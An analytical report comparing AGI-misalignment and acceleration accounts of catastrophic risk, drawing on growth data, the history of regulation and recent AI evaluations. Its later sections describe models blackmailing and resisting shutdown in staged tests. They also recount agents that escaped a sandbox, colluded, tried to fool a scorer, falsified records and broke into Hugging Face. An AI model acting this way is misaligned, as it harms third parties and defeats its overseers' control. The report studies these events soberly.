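If Grace is right and safety work keeps up, going faster is better whether the background hazard is 0.1% or 1% a year. If Yudkowsky is right, going slowly is best at 0.1%, but going fast is best at 1%, because waiting is then more dangerous than reaching AGI unprepared.

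Grace's reply works for growth that helps researchers think or test ideas faster. It works less well for growth that mainly goes toward more chips, which help people train large models more than they help people understand them. Because the effect of growth depends on what people spend it on, it seems unwise to favor or oppose growth in general.

Bostrom judges the background risk to be low compared with the risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on his book. He therefore thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding of how it works. It would also give small, less careful projects a better chance of building machine intelligence first.

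In the same post, Kenzi Amodei objects to Bostrom's judgement. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step on the way to spreading through space must be very hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a takeover by AI, because a rogue AI would spread just as visibly as its makers. Dangers that arrive before AI would then be worse than they look. The argument's weak point is that the hard step may instead lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of life. One reader of the post adds that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to have stopped so many civilisations.

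Competition complicates these calculations because it affects both speed and care. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes the outcome more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market. Above a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. So knowing that a policy will speed up AGI isn't enough to conclude that it will make AGI riskier.

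*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to proposals for slowing the leading AI companies. Slowing down spreads the same capability gains over more months. This adds state risk, because a dangerous model is in use for longer, and leaves transition risk unchanged. Delay helps only if researchers use the time to learn something that makes later models safer.

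Gan's example starts from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If development runs at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan then supposes that a company stops capability research and puts all its computing power into safety before resuming. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that resumes a year later can make the same 18 months of progress with one-eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for more safety work. In one version, the risk falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

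This very large benefit from a short delay depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes. In Gan's example, a company that used all its computing power for safety would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. Gan derived that rate from the forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured the real one. Gan also limits the delay to 12 months because a rival might catch up. If safety research were much less productive, the company could not make its models safe enough in that time.

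## What the history of technology and regulation shows

Two claims in the acceleration picture can be tested against history: that technological change speeds up, and that laws and institutions adapt more slowly than technology does. Most of this history predates modern AI, so it also gives some idea of how strong the acceleration picture would be without AI.

### Growth over ten thousand years

Nobody can measure technology directly over thousands of years, so economists estimate gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived near subsistence, and better techniques mainly led to population growth. Estimates of ancient output are therefore largely estimates of ancient population.

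Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the last two million years into three periods of steady exponential growth. While people lived by hunting, output doubled about every 224,000 years. Once farming dominated, from about 4900 BC, it doubled every 909 years. In the model he prefers, industry eventually brings the doubling time down to 6.3 years. Growth in each of the last two periods is more than a hundred times faster than in the one before, and another jump of that size would make output double every week or two. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson calls this only weak evidence that a new period might begin within a century.

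This extrapolation is weak because it rests on two transitions, or three if one counts the growth of animal brains, as Hanson does. The 6.3-year doubling time is also a projection. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he attributed to the shift to industry being only half complete. But output took about 19 years to double after 2000, so growth moved away from his projection.

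Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces separate periods with one continuous process. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, which he also models, it is

Growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. Growth is exponential if B is 0, but if B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, which makes sense if more people have more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. Using estimates since 10,000 BC, Roodman finds that B is about 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, an infinite number of doublings takes about 3,150 years. When the model starts from output in 2019, its median date for reaching infinite output is 2047.

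Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't predict that it will. He thinks the result may mean the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse because growth destroys something it depends on. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output rises steeply and then falls to zero.

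There is good reason to be wary of such dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade. Growth after 1960 also fell further and further below what Roodman's model predicts. The median date moves to 2175 when he fits the model to population alone, and to before 6600 BC when he fits it to income per person. He considers total output the most suitable series, but dates this far apart are a reason not to put much weight on 2047.

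The ancient data are an even bigger problem. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) finds that a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC comes from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He finds almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. A one-off change in the centuries around it would explain the record at least as well as steady acceleration.

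Garfinkel mainly tests whether growth rises in proportion to output, which would make B equal to 1. In reply, one commenter points out that any positive B still produces ever faster growth. Another accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but argues that the better data since 1500 fit continuous acceleration well, and that a model with several separate periods needs more adjustable numbers to fit them equally well. This is a fair defence of continuous acceleration as a hypothesis, but it doesn't make up for the missing data. The safest conclusion is that growth accelerated greatly between about 1500 and the middle of the twentieth century. Whether it had been accelerating for ten thousand years is unknown.

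### Fifty years of slower productivity growth

Since then the evidence has pointed the other way, at least in rich countries. Productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital don't explain, began to slow there about fifty years ago, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*.

The slowdown happened while countries were spending far more on research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) starts from the identity that growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number that the money could have hired.

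In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41. To check that this wasn't a quirk of national statistics, they repeated the calculation for particular products, diseases and firms.

| What they measured | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
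|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Soybean yields, narrower measure of research | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 |
| Lives saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| Sales of listed US firms | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell in almost every area studied. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, has come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But research productivity in cotton rose on one of two measures, and for some cancers it rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

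"Ideas are getting harder to find" is a slightly misleading summary. Bloom and colleagues define a constant flow of ideas as whatever produces constant percentage growth, and they admit their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that productivity naturally rises by roughly constant amounts, as in 100, 102, 104, rather than by a constant percentage, so its growth rate falls as its level rises. This can explain only part of the decline in research productivity. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year, it triples in about 75 years. Measuring absolute gains would then reduce the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about 13-fold, which is still very large.

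Others dispute what the decline means. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to. Patents are still associated with higher productivity growth, but growth not explained by patents has fallen. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, find that returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply from 1976 to 2018, and they think new products now make older research obsolete more quickly. If they are right, inventors may be as productive as ever while the economy gains less from what they invent. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can patent trivial improvements, but these findings make it harder to infer from slow growth that there is a shortage of inventions.

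Growth can also accelerate over the long run even as research gets harder. The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas get harder to find but that people's ability to find them has usually improved faster, which would make the last fifty years an aberration. In Roodman's model, too, growth can accelerate while research productivity falls, because a richer world puts more people and equipment into research. This depends on the number of researchers continuing to rise. In a standard model that Bloom and colleagues consider, long-run productivity growth is proportional to the growth rate of research effort, so growth stops if the number of researchers stops rising. American population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Countries can still add researchers by moving people from other jobs, but not forever.

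### What this leaves of an acceleration picture without AI

The claim that technology will keep speeding up looks weak without AI. The great acceleration seems to have ended decades ago in the countries closest to the technological frontier, and the obvious sources of more researchers are being used up. Someone looking only at these data would expect steady or slower growth this century. This supports Nielsen's willingness to leave the general problem to later generations if superintelligence were far off.

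Productivity is a poor measure of danger, however. The atomic bomb added little to anyone's output, and cheaper DNA synthesis could make an engineered epidemic much easier to cause without much effect on national income. The acceleration picture could therefore still hold for particular fields even if overall economic growth slowed. Supporting it would require evidence from those fields, such as the cost and skill involved in a dangerous experiment, which growth data don't include.

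Steady growth could also cause trouble if governments can handle only so many new technologies at once. An economy that grows by 2% a year adds twice as much output each year once it has doubled in size. If the number of new dangers grows with output, it will eventually exceed any fixed capacity to deal with them. But richer societies can also pay for more regulators and scientists, so the case for fearing accelerating technology even without AI depends on whether the capacity to govern grows too.

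### Why rules tend to come late

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have built factories and customers rely on the product, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply after discovering a mistake, and keeping alternatives available, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

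His dilemma exists even if technology advances at a constant speed, but faster adoption makes it worse. Suppose a chemical causes cancer after 20 years and becomes hard to replace after 30. Regulators then have ten years to act after the harm appears and before the chemical becomes hard to replace. If the chemical spreads so quickly that it becomes hard to replace after 15 years, they lose that opportunity, because the cancers still take 20 years to appear.

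In a 2011 book on what he and others call the "pacing problem", the legal scholar Gary Marchant made the stronger claim that technology is speeding up while law-making is slowing down. Legislatures are often deadlocked, agencies must follow longer procedures before issuing a rule, and courts take years to decide cases. Legislators also write many laws as if the technology they cover will stay much the same.

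The two explanations imply different remedies. If the obstacle is ignorance, early research into side effects will help, but if it is slow procedure, governments need faster ways to make and revise rules. Neither remedy helps much when governments understand a danger and expect to gain from creating it, as they did with nuclear weapons.

### Four dated cases

The length of a regulatory lag depends on when the count starts. Industrial chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, in the late 1920s, almost 60 years before the treaty that restricted them. For most of that time, nobody suspected that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. The 13 years between scientists' published warning and the treaty are therefore the test of how quickly institutions respond.

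| Technology | Starting point | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fission, December 1938; first bomb test, July 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, July 1968 | About 30 years from fission, 23 from the bomb |
| CFCs | Published warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' first joint warning, 1973 | Asilomar conference, February 1975; US guidelines, 1976 | About 2 years to the conference, 3 to the guidelines |
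| Mirror bacteria | Published warning, December 2024 | Leading researchers renounce the work at the same time | None for the voluntary response; no binding international ban by the end of 2025 |

Nuclear weapons technology moved much faster than the politics around it. The United States went from hearing about fission to testing a bomb in six and a half years, because it was at war and feared that Germany would build one first. Not every expert believed the bomb would work. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that it would never go off.

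After Hiroshima, governments knew how destructive nuclear weapons were, but they still struggled to agree on controls. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The superpowers finally agreed largely because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty let the five keep their weapons but committed them to negotiate disarmament. It seems to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and nine have it today, though alliances and cost are probably part of the reason.

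Efforts to protect the ozone layer went better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but producers disputed the science, and international negotiations moved slowly. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted, and countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and that the largest, DuPont, came to expect it could sell substitutes.

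The protocol also dealt sensibly with Collingridge's dilemma by requiring only a 50% cut at first and letting governments tighten the limits as evidence improved. By 1992 they had agreed to end nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. The world could tolerate the delay because ozone loss was gradual and reversible, though CFCs last so long that scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. A response to an engineered epidemic would be useless if it came 13 years late.

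Recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, got rules the fastest of the first three technologies. In 1973 scientists at a conference asked for a study of the hazards, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that research could resume with safeguards. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

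Asilomar was an unusually easy case. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on government grants, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. The guidelines legally bound only researchers with federal funding, and officials relaxed them within a few years because the feared accidents didn't happen. Asilomar shows that scientists can respond quickly to a possible danger, but it gives little evidence that they could have contained a real one or would have paused if rivals had been about to profit.

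Scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which immune systems might not recognise, before anyone could make them. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create these bacteria unless strong new evidence shows they would be safe. They thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life and, as Nielsen notes, publicly gave it up.

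In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss how to put the warning into practice. Banning a complete mirror bacterium is easier than deciding which earlier steps to restrict. Researchers disagree about those steps because mirror-image molecules, which the body breaks down slowly, could make useful drugs. One candidate for restriction is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. It could help produce such drugs but would also bring a living mirror cell closer. The response so far has been very fast but voluntary, and it will be tested when the work gets cheaper and someone who never signed the warning wants to do it.

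In these four cases, the speed of the response seems to depend less on how quickly the technology advanced than on who had to agree and what they would lose. A few scientists with little money at stake acted within about two years. Companies that could sell substitutes accepted rules in 13 years, and rival states took decades. The cases support the claim that governance often lags, but not Marchant's broader claim that the lag grows because technology speeds up, since the slowest response is also the oldest.

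### What the surviving record can't show

Four cases chosen by hand can't establish a typical lag. All four are well known partly because somebody eventually responded. Leaded petrol would be a gloomier example. American doctors warned about it in the 1920s, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, didn't stop until 2021. Choosing only scandals would create the opposite bias. Nielsen names leaded petrol, asbestos and climate change as hard cases, but thinks that for each there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. A fair test would use a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, including those that needed no new rules.

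Even a complete list would have another bias. If a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so every surviving society has a history without extinction, however dangerous its past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend on whether humanity's survival so far counts as evidence. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 is equally likely to have been 0.1% or 2%. The chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 is 92% in the first case and 19% in the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the more dangerous case falls from 50% to about 17%. If it doesn't count, because people can only observe that they survived, the probability stays at 50%. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right.

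Roodman runs into the same problem. When he extends his data back a million years, his model gives the early human economy a 98% chance of never taking off. He says the model may be roughly right and humanity very lucky, since only histories in which the economy took off would contain people who study growth. He says the model may also be wrong, and thinks it surely is to some extent.

Near misses can partly make up for the missing failures, because people survive to study them. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have used bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively, instead of chlorine in its refrigerants. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, before scientists understood the cause. Industry had not chosen chlorine to protect the ozone layer, so the success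 at Montreal owed something to luck as well as to good institutions. The anthropic shadow also doesn't hide every kind of existential catastrophe. People would survive to notice a permanent world dictatorship, so the absence of one is ordinary evidence about the risk, though only under past conditions.

The record is much less useful for assessing the AGI picture. It does help show whether governments act on early warnings and whether competitors hold back, and both would matter if AI systems began to show dangerous behaviour. But in the cases above, only people resisted control, such as chemical companies that lobbied against limits on CFCs and governments that hid nuclear programmes from inspectors. Carlsmith fears that AI systems would themselves resist control, which none of these earlier technologies did. The fact that artificial minds have never taken over is almost no evidence about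 the chance that they will, since until recently nothing existed that could have tried.

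## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI systems resist human control, and AI agents have also disobeyed instructions outside tests. Other researchers have studied how much AI helps people do dangerous things. Disobedience is evidence about alignment, but an AI that helps an attacker is following instructions, so its help is evidence about the harm that new technology makes possible.

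An observation favours one account of the main danger only if it was more probable under that account. Suppose someone gives the AGI account and the acceleration account even odds, then observes something that had an 80% chance of happening under the first and 40% under the second. The probability of the AGI account rises to 67%. If the chances were 80% and 70%, it would rise only to 53%. Most results so far are closer to the second case, because disobedient AI and unprepared institutions can easily coexist.

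### Staged tests of blackmail and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional firm's email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

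Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. Its researchers had closed off gentler options and placed the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail look like the obvious next step in a story. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in only 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the model had just been playing along with a story. Because the model's own remarks determined the groups, this isn't a proper experiment, but it suggests that a model may look safer in tests it recognises.

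Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It warned models that the computer would shut down partway through a set of easy mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also asked it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some newer models, including Grok 4, interfered with shutdown even when the instructions clearly told them not to. Confusion therefore explains some of the resistance but probably not all of it.

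Results like these are quite probable if the AGI account is right, and only somewhat less probable if the acceleration account is right. Human writing contains many descriptions of blackmailers, and a model trained on it may imitate one without having any lasting goal of its own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. For the test, it switched off some of the usual safeguards and ran tens of thousands of AI agents in environments that were supposed to be separate and closed. Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

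Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

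The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI says in its technical report that the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers they had reached this way. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and METR notes that the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the answers.

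METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. OpenAI's report instead describes agents looking for solutions, as Fortune (2026) had in July. Studying an overseer in order to deceive it is closer to the danger the AGI account describes than stealing answers, which is ordinary cheating. However, METR's staff had no time to check the classification carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

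The agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). A few held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person to ask for access to data. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried.

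### How closely the agents fit the AGI picture

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that led to the main model in the attack. This is a small-scale example of the AGI picture's second premise, since the developers wanted the models to learn a skill but rewarded them for the result, and the models learned other ways to get it.

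The agents also gathered resources, as Bostrom's convergence thesis would predict. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 had some interest in gaining shared computing systems or login details. Many expected these to be useful but had no clear idea how.

The evidence on survival is less straightforward. Some agents deliberately risked their own runs, or ended them early, so that others could learn about the scorer. One weighed its large remaining budget against the benefit to the group and concluded that sacrifice was rational. If the agent cared about the group's success, this still fits Bostrom's reasoning, in which survival is only a means to other goals. But it is a reason not to assume that every dangerous AI will try to save itself. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this kind of cooperation.

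The agents made few attempts to deceive people. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, but the falsifications that the investigators saw were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were innocent-looking descriptions of harmful changes to Hugging Face's software. The investigators found no plan to escape permanently or gain power over people. The agents were trying to pass a test, a far more modest aim than the fear of AGI assumes, but it still led them to do things that would be serious crimes if a person did them.

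METR's access was unusually good but limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices, relied on AI to read most of the material, and could not question the main model. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no removal mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

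Even with these limits, the agents' behaviour is clearly more probable if training tends to produce unintended goals that survive explicit restrictions, as the AGI picture requires. The acceleration picture is compatible with disobedient AI, since new products are often faulty, but doesn't depend on it. The incident therefore favours the AGI picture only moderately.

### The same attack as an institutional failure

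What people did during those weeks supports a different reading. OpenAI had several chances to intervene, according to its own account.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of a software service inside OpenAI | Staff traced an alert to the test and decided it could continue |
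| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocked the service offline | Staff found the intrusion, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's systems | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The messages were first seen six weeks before the attack. When testing resumed, leaders responsible for security incidents still didn't understand the importance of the message board. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies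 say*.

The company's response is very probable under the acceleration picture. It is also fairly probable under the AGI picture, because Carlsmith allows that competition may lead developers to deploy systems they don't fully control. If the agents' conduct favours the AGI picture and the company's response favours the acceleration picture, the incident as a whole is only weak evidence for one over the other.

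The attack is also hard to place using the two test questions from the start of the report. It would not have happened if every AI system had done what its operators wanted, but it happened without AGI, by most definitions. It is therefore a case of faulty AI short of AGI, a danger that neither account treats as central.

A list of mistakes isn't enough to support the institutional reading, because the acceleration account is specifically about the dangers of speed. If OpenAI would have made the same mistakes on a relaxed schedule, the incident is evidence of carelessness. Testing resumed two days after staff found the July intrusion, which may have been haste, but the published timeline doesn't establish why it resumed then.

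The Decoder reports that METR has called for deeper investigations after incidents like this. These would examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. The answers would help distinguish between the readings.

| Question | Answer that would support misaligned agency | Answer that would support institutions failing to keep up |
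|---|---|---|
| Do such agents still attack when every task has an honest solution? | Yes, often | Rarely |
| Does the behaviour survive training that no longer rewards cheating? | Yes, or it returns in new situations | No |
| Would the agents have hidden from people or done greater harm if it helped them? | Yes | No, they would have stopped |
| Why did staff let the test continue in June? | They understood the danger and couldn't contain it | They lacked the time or experience to recognise it |

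OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. If both claims are correct, better management could have prevented this incident.

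They are less reassuring about future systems. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven attackers out of 700, and in July a few agents' discoveries drew in hundreds. The monitoring also depends on agents reasoning openly about what they are doing. The July agents mostly did, but a system that hid its reasoning would defeat the monitoring, so evidence that models are learning to hide their reasoning would most strengthen the AGI picture.

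One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Taken literally, this already looks too pessimistic, because AI developers soon got more warnings.

### Another incident and a shelved release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar problem. It gave agents internet access during a cyber test so they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

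AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. Because AISI doesn't sell AI, the incident makes it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on one company's training methods or haste. This slightly favors the AGI picture. But even the government's specialists underestimated what agents would do with ordinary access, as one would expect under the acceleration picture.

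In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators authorised. The problem remained two months after the attack, which suggests that it is hard to fix, and this is more probable under the AGI picture. But the company found the fault and held back a valuable product, which is mild evidence against the claim that institutions can't respond in time.

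Neither inference is strong. The news is based on a company's private tests, and outsiders would need the failure rates to judge whether this model was worse than earlier ones or OpenAI had become stricter. By December AISI had tested how well a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could attack a network, but those results don't show whether OpenAI had solved the problem with scope.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

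The second kind of evidence concerns AI that helps people. Many fears about engineered epidemics rest on the assumption that a chatbot could replace the years of training a biologist needs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, along with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

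The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They tried to learn skills that together resemble those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the AI models ran without their safety filters. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

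The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

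So few people finished that the main result can't rule out a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have missed the effect 64% of the time. It should find nothing at least 95% of the time if AI makes no difference. Someone who first thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should therefore still give the doubling about a 40% chance after a null result. The same calculation for a tripling, which the trial would have missed 27% of the time, gives about 22%.

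The models are also out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The effect was much larger on work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

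The two results are compatible if information is becoming easier to get while practical skill remains scarce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the evidence mixed and adds that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows. A trained biologist can spot a bad suggestion that a novice would follow. AI may therefore give the most help to a small group of people who already have some skill, and a trial of beginners would not include them.

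The trial found a weak effect on novices, which would be somewhat less likely if AI had already put biological weapons within reach of amateurs. It therefore counts a little against the most urgent version of the acceleration picture. It barely affects the broader version, which covers the years ahead and includes other technologies, such as cheaper DNA synthesis. The result is roughly neutral on the AGI picture, which implies nothing about how beginners perform in a laboratory.

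### Attacks on a simulated company

AI systems have done much better in tests of computer attacks, which need no manual skill. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI test that simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

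Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, but took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

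These figures come from one small artificial network with no real users. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. Some protections were off for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because better tools or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

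This rapid improvement is highly probable under the acceleration picture. It is also probable under the AGI picture, which requires AI to become very capable too. But the Hugging Face attack depended on disobedience, while the models in this test did as they were told, so the test illustrates a danger that remains even if AI obeys.

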